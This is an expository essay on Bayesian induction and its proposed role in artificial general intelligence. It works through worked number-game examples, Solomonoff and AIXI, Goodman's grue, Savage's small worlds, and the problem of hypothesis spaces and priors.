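# Bayesian induction and artificial general intelligence

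## What Bayesian induction is and why it was proposed as a basis for general intelligence

Bayesian induction is a method of learning from evidence in which a learner lists some hypotheses, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule as new evidence comes in. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman whose essay on it was published after his death. In the second half of the twentieth century, Bayesian induction became the leading account among philosophers of science of how evidence supports a theory. Norton, a critic who predicts its decline, recounts this history in his survey *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*.

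Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have gone further and treated Bayesian induction as a blueprint for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could learn and act well in almost any setting. Designers cannot program such a machine's tasks in advance, so it needs a way of learning that works for any subject. Bayes's rule is appealing because its arithmetic is the same for the orbits of planets as for the meaning of a new word.

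### Hume's problem

Induction is inference from things observed to things not yet observed, such as concluding that the next loaf of bread will nourish people because bread has done so in the past. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what reasoning supports such inferences and could find none. Logic alone cannot support them, because one can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course and the next loaf will be poisonous. Experience cannot support them either, because every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and defending that assumption by its past successes is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". Hume thought that people continue to make inductions out of custom.

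Henderson describes a possible way around this in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume's argument about logic shows that no reasoning from first principles can establish that the next loaf *will* nourish, but it does not obviously rule out establishing that the loaf will *probably* nourish. Probability theory seems a likely source of such reasoning. Norton presents Bayes's theorem as part of a reply to Hume, while Henderson says only that it may have been.

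### Bayes's rule and the number game

In Hume's day mathematicians mostly used probability to reason from a known cause to its likely effects. For example, if 60 of every 100 balls in an urn were white, they could work out how often to expect a white ball in a draw. Induction requires reasoning in the other direction, from the balls drawn to the contents of the urn. Bayes approached this problem by assigning probabilities to hypotheses about the urn as well as to the draws.

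A few terms are needed. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and the *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses to which the learner can give one. The *prior*, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis H before the learner takes the evidence E into account. The *likelihood*, P(E | H), is the probability that H gives to that evidence. The *posterior*, P(H | E), is the probability of H afterwards. Bayes's rule connects them:

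P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator, P(E), is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis in the space, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. *Updating* means replacing the prior with the posterior.

A guessing game illustrates the rule. It is a simpler version of one that Tenenbaum used in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* to study how people generalise. Someone secretly picks a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100, then draws numbers from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The learner has to work out the set from the draws. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses. One is "even numbers", which has 50 members and a prior of 0.9. The other is "powers of two above 1", which has six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and a prior of 0.1. The first draw is 16.

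| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 16 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0.9 | 1/50 = 0.02 | 0.0180 | 0.52 |
| Powers of two above 1 | 0.1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.0167 | 0.48 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0347. After one draw, the powers-of-two hypothesis has gone from unlikely to nearly even odds.

Suppose the next three draws are 8, 2 and 64. The draws are independent, so the likelihood of all four is the likelihood of one raised to the fourth power. For even numbers that is (1/50)⁴, or 0.00000016, and multiplying by the prior of 0.9 gives 0.000000144. For powers of two it is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.00077, and multiplying by the prior of 0.1 gives 0.000077. Dividing by the total of the two products gives powers of two a probability of 0.998. Odds are sometimes easier to follow. Each draw of a power of two multiplies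 the odds in favour of the smaller set by 50/6, or roughly 8.3, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 before the first draw to about 536 to 1 after the fourth.

Both hypotheses fit all four draws: 16, 8, 2 and 64. But "even numbers" has become less probable, because four random draws from the 50 even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle: among hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones gain probability relative to larger ones, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples.

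To predict the next draw, the learner averages the probabilities that the hypotheses give it, weighted by their posteriors, so she does not have to choose a single hypothesis. After the single draw 16, the chance that the next number is 32 is 0.48 × 1/6 + 0.52 × 1/50, or about 0.09. The chance that it is 10, which only "even numbers" allows, is 0.52 × 1/50, or about 0.01. After all four draws, these chances become 0.166 and 0.00004.

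The learner has assumed that the fifth draw will come from the same set as the first four, by the same random procedure. This is a version of the assumption Hume questioned, that the future will resemble the past. She has also assumed the priors. Given these assumptions, every step from the past draws to the future one is arithmetic. On Henderson's reading, empirical assumptions enter at exactly these points, so the probabilistic framework clarifies what an induction presupposes without justifying it from nothing. Some philosophers are content with that because they see Bayes's rule as a kind of logic, which needs premises as any logic does.

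### Why credences should obey probability

The best-known argument that degrees of belief, or credences, should obey the rules of probability is about money. Suppose a woman's credence that it will rain is 0.6, and her credence that it will not is also 0.6. She should think 60 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and collects £1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and people whose credences break the rules of probability are always open to one.

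The physicist Richard Cox argued from consistency instead. He showed that if plausibility is expressed in numbers, and the number for a compound claim depends in certain reasonable ways on the numbers for its parts, then those numbers must be probabilities, apart from a possible change of scale. The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew developed a more recent argument based on distance from the truth. The woman's forecasts have a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 have a lower error of 0.50 in both cases.

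Norton is not persuaded by the arguments from bets and consistency. A person may decline to bet, and Cox's conditions look compulsory mainly to someone who already thinks of belief as probability. Norton judges that no vindication is widely accepted, and that Bayesians reject one another's arguments for the conclusion they share.

Even if the arguments work, they require only that credences fit together. A learner who started the number game at 0.5 and 0.5 would be just as coherent as the one who started at 0.9 and 0.1, but after the draw of 16 she would give powers of two a credence of 0.89, while the other would give 0.48. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes this permissiveness as part of the "Bayesian establishment view", on which rationality demands coherent credences and updating by the rule but leaves the prior open. Even the demand for updating needs a separate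 argument, because credences can be coherent on Monday and coherent on Tuesday without having changed by the rule in between. Sterkenburg notes that Colin Howson, a leading Bayesian philosopher, did not count updating among the core principles.

### From inductive logic to machines

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, wanted a measure of evidential support that did not depend on personal hunches. He spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a new inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. His *On Inductive Logic* treats one kind of probability as a logical relation between two sentences, called the "degree of confirmation". Once a formal language and its measure of confirmation were chosen, logical analysis would determine how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, much as it determines validity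 in deductive logic.

Choosing the measure was the hard part, as a small example shows. If each of four balls is either blue or not, there are 16 possible arrangements. Giving each arrangement the same probability, which looks like the most neutral choice, makes learning impossible, because after two blue balls the chance that the third is blue is still one half. Another option is to divide the probability equally among the five possible totals of blue balls, from none to four, and then divide each share equally among the arrangements with that total. Two blue balls then raise the chance that the third is blue to three quarters. Norton relates that Carnap ran into the first result and adjusted the weights until examples supported further examples. Norton seems right that the added assumption made induction succeed here, since the probability calculus was the same both times.

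Ray Solomonoff discussed induction with Carnap as a physics student. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, he was among the ten or so participants in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he circulated a memo there called *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956). The memo describes a machine that learns simple arithmetic from correctly worked examples. The machine keeps patterns that have been useful in prediction and combines them into new ones using a small set of transformations. It then tests the new patterns, discards the useless ones and repeats the process. Solomonoff wrote that how to combine old methods into new trial methods was "the critical problem in all problem solving and induction".

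At the same workshop, Solomonoff raised the problem of predicting how a sequence will continue. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wondered whether, if one saw a machine print the start of the sequence and then carry on, one would not accept its continuation as a reasonable extrapolation. The participants took the idea no further that summer, but Solomonoff tied prediction to programs in a 1960 report and then in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). One of the 1964 models is a Bayesian learner whose priors depend on the lengths of the computer programs that would output the data. This work led to the universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

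The 1956 machine had to make its hypotheses, whereas the 1964 theory starts with all of them and only has to weigh them. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi explains why the later theory mattered to AI. Finding a valid prior is arguably a central problem of the field, and the theory supplied a single prior that could replace any computable one and give almost the same predictions. Vitányi also notes that no computer can calculate this prior.

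The physicist Edwin Jaynes applied Cox's approach to an imagined machine. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), Jaynes asks the reader to imagine designing a robot that reasons about how plausible propositions are. He sets out conditions that its reasoning ought to meet and derives the rules of probability from them. The robot is a teaching device that he did not mean anyone to build, but it makes a norm for people read like a specification for a machine. Its users supply the propositions it reasons about.

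Around 2000, Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with sequential decision theory and called the resulting agent AIXI. He explains the reasoning in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). If an agent knew the true probabilities governing its environment, decision theory would determine its best action. Since the agent does not know them, AIXI uses a Bayesian average over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under that average. Hutter calls this the first complete theory of AI and says that it leaves "only" computational problems (the quotation marks are his), but he also acknowledges in the article that a convincing sense in which AIXI is optimal was still missing.

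### A norm, a design and a description

Psychologists, meanwhile, had taken up Bayes's rule to explain human reasoning. Tenenbaum showed eight subjects one or four examples from a hidden set of numbers and asked how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong. After 16 alone, the ratings were spread out, with a mild preference for numbers that seemed similar. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, subjects rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they favoured numbers close by. A Bayesian model with 5,083 hypotheses, nearly all of them intervals of consecutive numbers, reproduced all these patterns and accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74 percent, and one that used only the best-fitting hypothesis, without averaging, accounted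 for 47 percent. The sample was small and the model had two adjustable settings, but the same arithmetic as in the two-hypothesis game does produce the change from vague similarity to a sharp rule.

Tenenbaum's data concern what some people do, and would be just as interesting if Bayesian reasoning were a bad idea, whereas the Dutch book argument concerns how credences *ought* to fit together. That argument would hold even if everyone violated that standard daily. Hutter's claim is about how to specify an intelligent machine, and a designer can use Bayes's rule without holding any view about human psychology.

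Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. The universal prior is incomputable, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the machine, because whatever they build will be an approximation, and someone must then show that the approximation is good. This is much less damaging to the norm, since ideals are often out of reach. Similarly, a good fit to behaviour does not reveal the mechanism that produces it. Tenenbaum offers the model as an account of the problem that the mind solves and suggests that separate brain circuits may handle the rule-like and the similarity-like cases, in which case people would match Bayes's rule without anything in their heads computing it. The same caution applies to artificial neural networks. Sterkenburg reports that Solomonoff's theory has recently gained attention as a possible help in understanding why modern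 networks learn as well as they do. If it does help, we will have learned something about what the networks do, but not that their designers followed Bayes or should have.

On any of the three claims, the rule redistributes probability within an existing hypothesis space and does not explain where the hypotheses come from. Tenenbaum mentions the set {2, 8, 16, 64}, or "powers of two, except 4 and 32", as a hypothesis that is logically possible but psychologically absurd. It gives the four draws of the number game a likelihood of (1/4)⁴, about five times what "powers of two" gives them. The learner who reached 0.998 had no evidence against this hypothesis, but she never considered it because it was not on her list. In Tenenbaum's model the experimenter wrote the list, guided by an earlier analysis of which small numbers people find similar. A general intelligence would have nobody to write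 its list, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued that general intelligence consists in creating new explanations, not weighing old ones.

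## Listing the hypotheses the learner can consider

A Bayesian learner needs a list of hypotheses before she can apply Bayes's rule, because each prior and likelihood belongs to a particular hypothesis and the rule's denominator is a sum over the whole list. The list therefore limits her conclusions, which assign weights to the hypotheses on it, and her predictions, which are weighted averages of the predictions those hypotheses make.

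A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the learner observes, because updating only multiplies the prior. A hypothesis missing from the list has no probability at all, not even zero, and updating cannot give it one. Wu (2026) points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that conditioning on evidence changes the probabilities a learner has assigned to events but adds no new events.

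### Certainty that comes from the list

Suppose the learner in the number game starts again with her two hypotheses, "even numbers" at 0.9 and "powers of two above 1" at 0.1, and this time the draws are 16, 4, 36 and 64. After 16 and 4, she favours powers of two, at 0.89. The third draw, 36, is not a power of two, so that hypothesis drops to zero and "even numbers" rises from 0.11 to 1.

The hidden set may well be "even squares", which has five members up to 100: 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. Four random draws from the even numbers would all be squares only about once in 10,000 tries. The learner's posterior doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with one another and she has only one left. If the set is the even squares, every later draw will also be even, so she will stay certain of a false hypothesis.

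A tiny prior for "even squares" would have been enough to change the outcome. In the table, the prior of "even numbers" stays at about 0.9, and the fifth and sixth draws are assumed to be even squares too.

| Prior of "even squares" | Posterior after four draws | Posterior after six draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

A learner who gives a hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million needs three more draws to catch up with a learner who starts at one in a thousand, but a learner who starts at zero never catches up.

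A longer list helps, but it can still omit the right hypothesis. The 5,083 hypotheses in Tenenbaum's model include "even numbers" and "square numbers" but not "even squares". Given 16, 4, 36 and 64, the model would assign about 97 percent of its probability to "square numbers", and so about a one-in-two chance that the next number is an odd square, such as 25 or 81. Drawing more even squares would only raise the probability of "square numbers", since no other set on the list fits them as well. Tenenbaum acknowledges that the list captures "only a fraction" of the hypotheses people might bring to the game.

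### The language in which the learner writes the list

Listing the hypotheses requires a vocabulary, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the choice of vocabulary matters more than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* begins its account by noting that one piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, whereas one man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so something other than form must make the first one good.

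Goodman then invented the word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about the first emerald examined after the date, but they give the past observations the same likelihood. Bayesian updating on those observations therefore leaves the odds between the two hypotheses where the priors set them.

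Whether "grue" or "green" has a definition that mentions a date depends on the language we start with. In ours it is "grue", which seems a natural reason to exclude it from induction. Carnap proposed something like this, restricting induction to purely qualitative words. But suppose a community grows up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to things examined before the date and blue, or not so examined and green. They would have to define "green" as "examined before the date and grue, or not so examined and bleen", whereas they could use "grue" without mentioning a date. The two languages are completely symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or definitions picks out the better one.

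Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*, the idea that we project "green" and not "grue" because people have used "green" in many past predictions. This plausibly describes what people do, but it does little to help the designer of a learning machine, which has no past practice unless it adopts ours. The number-game learner avoided such rivals only because her list did not include "even up to the fourth draw, odd from then on".

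An essay in Glass Bead uses the problems of Hume and Goodman to criticise programmes for artificial general intelligence that equate intelligence with inductive prediction. Goodman's grue seems to me a strong objection to the claim that induction alone is sufficient. The objection doesn't apply to a designer who says that the vocabulary comes from a source other than induction, but the designer must then explain what that source is.

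### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern Bayesian decision theory, saw a related difficulty. In an example from his *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so a table of three acts and two states covers everything that might happen. If he is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, he can divide each state in two and work with four. Savage thought this method would work in general, and it does work for any doubt the man can put into words.

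Taken to its limit, the method requires a person to consider every state of the world and every possible policy, and to choose a plan for the rest of life now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond human ability. People instead confine their attention to a *small world*, an isolated problem in which such a table is feasible. Savage could give no criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice rests on judgement and experience. He tried to analyse small worlds by treating each of their states as a bundle of states of a "grand world" that contains everything of concern to the person. This shows what a small world leaves out. For example, a car buyer might treat "owning the convertible" as a definite outcome, although its value depends on whether a holiday in the sun ever happens. But the analysis defines the small world in terms of a grand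 world that nobody can write down, and which Savage admits to discussing with "tongue in cheek".

The economist Ken Binmore uses the term *large world* for a situation whose possibilities nobody can work through in advance. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage had a reason to restrict his theory to small worlds. Savage's axioms require only consistency, and a decision-maker can justify using them by imagining each piece of evidence that might arrive, asking what she would then believe, and adjusting her opinions until they are all consistent. Nobody can do this in science, because we cannot guess which possibilities later scientists will take seriously. No one thinks Isaac Newton should have considered that velocities might not add in the ordinary way near the speed of light. Binmore concludes that when such a surprise arrives, a sensible person may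 need to think afresh, and her new opinions need not match what Bayes's rule would have produced from her old ones.

A learner can be limited by too little computing power or by missing concepts. Savage said that people could not plan even a game of chess by considering every possibility in advance, yet the rules of chess determine every legal position, and Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition. The difficulty in chess is the amount of calculation, so a faster machine helps. In Newton's case, nobody had the concepts needed to state the alternatives. More computing power does not obviously help with that, unless some of it is used to form new concepts. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer, which can show that no other design for a can uses less tin, with an aircraft company, which cannot show that a flight control system is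 optimal for every condition the system may meet.

### Where the concepts come from

Wu argues that a learner can become more confident in a hypothesis, such as that one event causes another, without this explaining how she acquired the concepts in it, such as causation. Wu uses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and shifts her probabilities among green, blue and violet. Jeffrey's version of updating can handle this shift even though she learns no new fact with certainty, but it does not explain how she acquired the idea of violet.

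Wu also constructs a small case to show how easily a test can miss the difference. In each round, a hidden switch determines whether the correct response is to copy a digit or to flip it, and one example reveals the setting. Two systems see the example, update identically, and report the right probability when asked. The first system also writes the setting into the memory that controls its responses. The second leaves that memory on "copy", so it responds correctly in only half the rounds on average. If an experimenter writes the correct setting into both memories, both systems respond perfectly and nobody can tell them apart. A learner's success with a resource that the experimenter supplied therefore does not show that the learner could have acquired it. Tenenbaum's model also relies on a supplied resource, since its good fit to people's ratings depends on a list that Tenenbaum wrote.

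Wu claims only that the operation of updating is insufficient, and grants that a larger Bayesian architecture may construct new expressions or extend its domain. The main example is a model by Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that begins with a symbol to which its designers gave no meaning. As the model learns causal laws, the symbol comes to stand for intervention, an action from outside that changes one variable. Wu accepts that the model really learns a concept's role, but notes that the designers supplied the logic and the perceptual inputs. Following Hume, Wu also asks where our feeling that a causal connection is necessary comes from. Someone who only wants a machine to predict and intervene well can reasonably leave that question aside, but the claim that updating is insufficient is much harder to avoid, because it follows from what updating is.

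Wu discusses a more general puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If people learn concepts by forming and testing hypotheses, then to learn "square number" a learner must test something like "the set contains the square numbers". She cannot form that hypothesis unless she can already think of square numbers. By testing it, she can find out which concept fits the examples, but she already had the concept. Fodor allowed that experience could play a part in acquiring concepts, but concluded that it must do so by some route other than hypothesis testing. Hume's theory that simple ideas are copies of experiences would provide one such route, because the learner does not have to guess what an experience will be like before having it.

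Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a similar complaint in psychology. Their *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) criticised research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, with no account of the processes and representations behind it. They compared this approach to Behaviorism, which also set mechanisms aside. On Wu's reading, their criticism already covers the hypothesis space. A model that matches people's judgements after its designer has chosen the hypotheses leaves a large part of the learning unexplained. *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), their response to commentators, recommended an "enlightened" alternative that combines rational analysis with mechanism.

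Two of the replies agreed with more than they disputed. In *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) agreed that Bayesian work should take account of psychological processes, but rejected the division into two camps, arguing that the enlightened research depends on the fundamental kind. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik defended a specific proposal about representations, that children have structured causal models of the world. She described Bayesian inference as "one mechanism" by which they learn these models, which allows for others.

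### Spaces that nobody has to write out

The usual technical reply to these objections is that a designer can supply a few basic concepts and a grammar for combining them, instead of writing down the hypotheses one at a time. The idea has a long history in psychology. Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe early experiments on how people learn rules such as "large and red and round", in which researchers tried to predict a concept's difficulty from the complexity of its expression.

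A toy grammar for the number game can generate hypotheses that nobody has listed. Its basic concepts are "even", "square" and "power of two above 1". To generate a hypothesis, the learner picks one of these with probability 0.3 each, or, with probability 0.1, forms "A and B", where she generates A and B by the same procedure. The grammar produces "even squares" in two ways, as "even and square" and as "square and even", so its prior is 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.018, if we ignore longer ways of writing the same set.

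"Square numbers" starts with a prior probability of 0.3, much higher than that of "even squares". But it has ten members and "even squares" has five, so each even square drawn doubles the odds in favour of "even squares". After 16, 4, 36 and 64, the two are almost equally probable, with "even squares" at 0.49. After ten such draws, the probability of "even squares" would be 0.98.

This overcomes the failure described at the start of this section, because the learner found the true hypothesis even though the designer had not anticipated it. It also deals with part of Fodor's puzzle, since a learner can form a hypothesis about even squares by combining concepts she already has.

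Because "A and B" can contain further "and"s, the grammar generates infinitely many expressions, but they pick out only five different sets. Adding "or" and "not" raises the number to 64, but still no expression separates 3 from 5, because both are odd and neither is a square or a power of two. The learner could therefore never arrive at "multiples of three" without a new basic concept or a grammar that includes some arithmetic. At the extreme, a full programming language can express every computable hypothesis, as in Solomonoff's theory. With a weaker grammar, the learner may have infinitely many expressions but only a few distinct hypotheses.

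### Categories that open as data arrive

Another reply is to use *nonparametric* models. Despite the name, these models have parameters, but their number can grow with the data. A common example is the Chinese restaurant process, which assigns items to categories when the number of categories is unknown.

Observations can be pictured as customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each table is a category. If *n* people are already seated, the next customer joins a table of *k* people with probability k/(n + α) and starts a new table with probability α/(n + α). A larger α makes new tables more likely. Large categories therefore tend to grow, but a new one is always possible. With α set to 1, the expected number of tables is about 5 after 100 customers and between 7 and 8 after 1,000.

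Suppose a naturalist has sorted four beetles into two kinds, three in the first and one in the second, and α is 1. Before she looks at the fifth beetle, it has a 3/5 chance of belonging to the first kind, a 1/5 chance of belonging to the second and a 1/5 chance of belonging to a new one. The beetle turns out to be blue. In her model, blue has a probability of 0.01 in the first kind and 0.02 in the second. A new kind is equally likely to be any of five colours, so blue has a probability of 0.2 in a new kind.

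| Category | Prior | Likelihood of blue | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Second kind | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| New kind | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.80 |

The naturalist used Bayes's rule to conclude that she has probably found a third kind of beetle. This case challenges the claim that a Bayesian learner can never add a category.

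However, the category she has added is of a type that her model already described. Every way of sorting the beetles had a positive prior from the start, including all the ways with three kinds, and the blue beetle made some of those more probable. A new kind can differ from the old ones in how often each of the five colours occurs. If the important difference were in the beetles' songs, and the model had no variable for sound, adding tables would never capture it. Wu makes a similar observation about a hierarchical model by Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum. That model learns from many categories how much their features tend to vary and applies this to new ones, but the meanings of the features are fixed in advance.

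### Possible hypotheses and entertained ones

Both replies rely on a distinction between the hypotheses a learner could represent and those she is now considering. Wu credits Perfors with the terms "latent" and "explicit" hypothesis spaces. The latent space contains everything the learner's concepts and grammar can express. The explicit space contains the few hypotheses she has formed and is comparing.

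Given this distinction, the learner's false certainty is an error of calculation that she can correct. Suppose she has the toy grammar but has so far thought of only "even numbers" and "powers of two above 1". After 36 appears, she divides all her probability among the hypotheses she has thought of and gives "even numbers" a probability of 1. Relative to everything her grammar can express, its probability is only about 0.005. If "even squares" occurs to her later, she can work out its prior from the grammar and its likelihood from the draws she remembers, and give it the weight it should have had all along. She could not make this correction if the prior of "even squares" were truly zero.

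Listing the hypotheses also clarifies what people disagree about when they ask whether a machine has learned a new concept. Wu discusses a model by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman that acquires number concepts by assembling small programs. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield accept that the computation works but deny that it shows the deep conceptual change its designers describe. For Wu, the answer depends on what it means to have a concept. The model could express its number concepts in principle before it saw any data, so it acquired them only if having a concept means being able to use it. This second standard seems more useful for judging a machine, since by the first a machine already has every concept it could ever express, including those it can't yet use.

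How a hypothesis gets from the latent space into the explicit one remains unexplained. This requires search, and Bayes's rule does not specify where to search. The latent space itself is also unexplained. The toy grammar cannot express "multiples of three", so the learner will not consider that hypothesis however long it thinks. Similarly, a naturalist whose model records only colour cannot consider hypotheses about a beetle's song.

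A designer could try to avoid the second problem by listing every subset of the numbers from 1 to 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰, and the true set must be among them. But if the learner gave every subset the same prior, she would learn nothing from 16, 4, 36 and 64 about which unseen number to expect, just as equal weights prevented learning in Carnap's case of the four balls. For every set that contains 100 and not 37, there is another that differs only in containing 37 instead of 100. The two sets are the same size and fit the draws equally well, so she would think 37 as likely as 100 to come next. To expect some unseen numbers more than others, she has to give some sets higher priors than others.

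## Setting the priors, and what the evidence adds to them

"Powers of two except 32" is an odd guess in the number game, but it fits the draws 16, 8, 2 and 64 better than "powers of two above 1". It has five members (2, 4, 8, 16 and 64) instead of six, so each draw has a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/6. Over four draws, this multiplies the odds in its favour by (6/5)⁴, or about 2.07. A learner who began with equal priors for the two sets would now consider the set without 32 about twice as likely as the set with it.

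Hardly anyone would conclude that from four draws. A learner who follows Bayes's rule can avoid the conclusion only by giving the set with the gap a lower prior. If she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against that set, the odds are still about 480 to 1 against it after the fourth draw. More draws would settle the question. If the hidden set contains 32, that number will take six more draws to appear, on average, and one appearance rules out the set with the gap. If the hidden set doesn't contain 32, each draw multiplies the odds in favor of the set with the gap by 6/5, and that set becomes the more probable one at the 38th draw.

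### Theories that fit the evidence equally well

Some rivals neither gain nor lose. "Powers of two up to the fourth draw, odd numbers from then on" gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 exactly the probability that "powers of two" gives them, so updating multiplies both priors by the same number. For any two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ with equal likelihoods,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)

Norton illustrates this with an image borrowed from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Mud covers a table top, where each point is a possibility and the depth of the mud is its probability. When evidence rules out a region, the learner sweeps the mud off it and piles it onto the rest, keeping the proportions there the same, so a spot that was twice as deep as its neighbour stays twice as deep.

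The philosopher Karl Popper called this result "shattering". He held that science advances without induction, by guessing theories and trying to refute them. Masrani (2019), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, restates Popper's argument with swans. "All swans are white" entails that the swans seen in Austria are white. So does "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white". Both laws give the Austrian observations a probability of 1, so the observations make both laws more probable but don't change the ratio between them, which the priors set. Because the evidence can never favour the sensible generalisation over the silly one, Masrani concludes that probabilistic induction is impossible. Since people do discover laws of nature, Masrani infers that they don't do so using the probability calculus.

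The identity is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Suppose a learner gives "all swans are white" a prior of 1 percent and the violet law a prior of 0.01 percent. She spreads the other 98.99 percent over hypotheses on which a long run of white Austrian swans had one chance in a thousand. After seeing that run, she gives "all swans are white" about 90 percent and the violet law about 0.9 percent. She now expects white swans outside Austria because of what she saw in Austria. If she had swapped the two priors, she would expect violet ones just as confidently. The evidence made the hypotheses that fitted it badly much less probable, but the relative probability of the two laws still came from her prior.

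Bayesians such as Colin Howson, who treat Bayes's rule as a logic and the priors as its premises, are happy with this division of labour. Their view seems a good answer to the charge that probabilistic induction is impossible, but it concedes most of Hume's argument, since the premises still lack a justification.

Masrani's proof also covers only laws that entail the evidence. The hypotheses in the number game entail no particular draw, which is why four draws could separate "even numbers" from "powers of two" although both allow all four. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, note that the identity requires only equal likelihoods. In an example they take from Popper, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation were equally compatible with the evidence available in 1917, so any Bayesian preference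 between them that year would have come from the priors. New observations can break such a tie, as measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse did, unless the two theories agree about every possible observation.

Popper also argued that a universal law has a prior probability of zero, which would make favourable priors unavailable. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains that no evidence can then raise that probability. A famous calculation by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the idea some support. He supposed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and gave equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. After *n* sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.92 after ten. But after those ten, the chance that the sun rises on each of the next hundred days is only 0.10, and the chance that it rises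 for ever is zero, however many sunrises have been observed.

That zero comes from Laplace's prior, which spreads probability evenly over a continuous range of values, so no single value receives any. A learner could instead assign 10 percent to "the sun always rises" and spread the other 90 percent as Laplace did. Ten sunrises would then raise the probability of "always" to 55 percent, and a hundred would raise it to 92. Both priors are consistent with the rules of probability.

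### Equal priors

A learner with no reason to prefer one possibility to another can treat them fairly by giving them the same probability, a rule called the *principle of indifference*. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the learner divides up the possibilities.

Suppose she knows that the hidden set is the powers of two above 1, with at most one missing. There are seven such sets, one full and six with a gap, so she could give each a prior of 1/7. After she sees 16, 8, 2 and 64, any gap must be at 4 or 32, and the full set has a posterior of 0.19. But she could instead give "no gap" and "a gap" a prior of one half each, and divide the second half equally among the six sets with a gap. The full set's posterior would then be 0.59, and neither way of assigning the priors is obviously the neutral one.

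Norton gives a well-known version with a glass of wine and water. The ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2. Dividing that range into three equal intervals and treating them with indifference gives the interval from 1/2 to 1 a probability of 1/3. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/2 and 2, but the same mixtures have a water-to-wine ratio between 1 and 2, which covers two of the three intervals and so has a probability of 2/3. Somebody who knows nothing more about the glass can therefore justify either probability.

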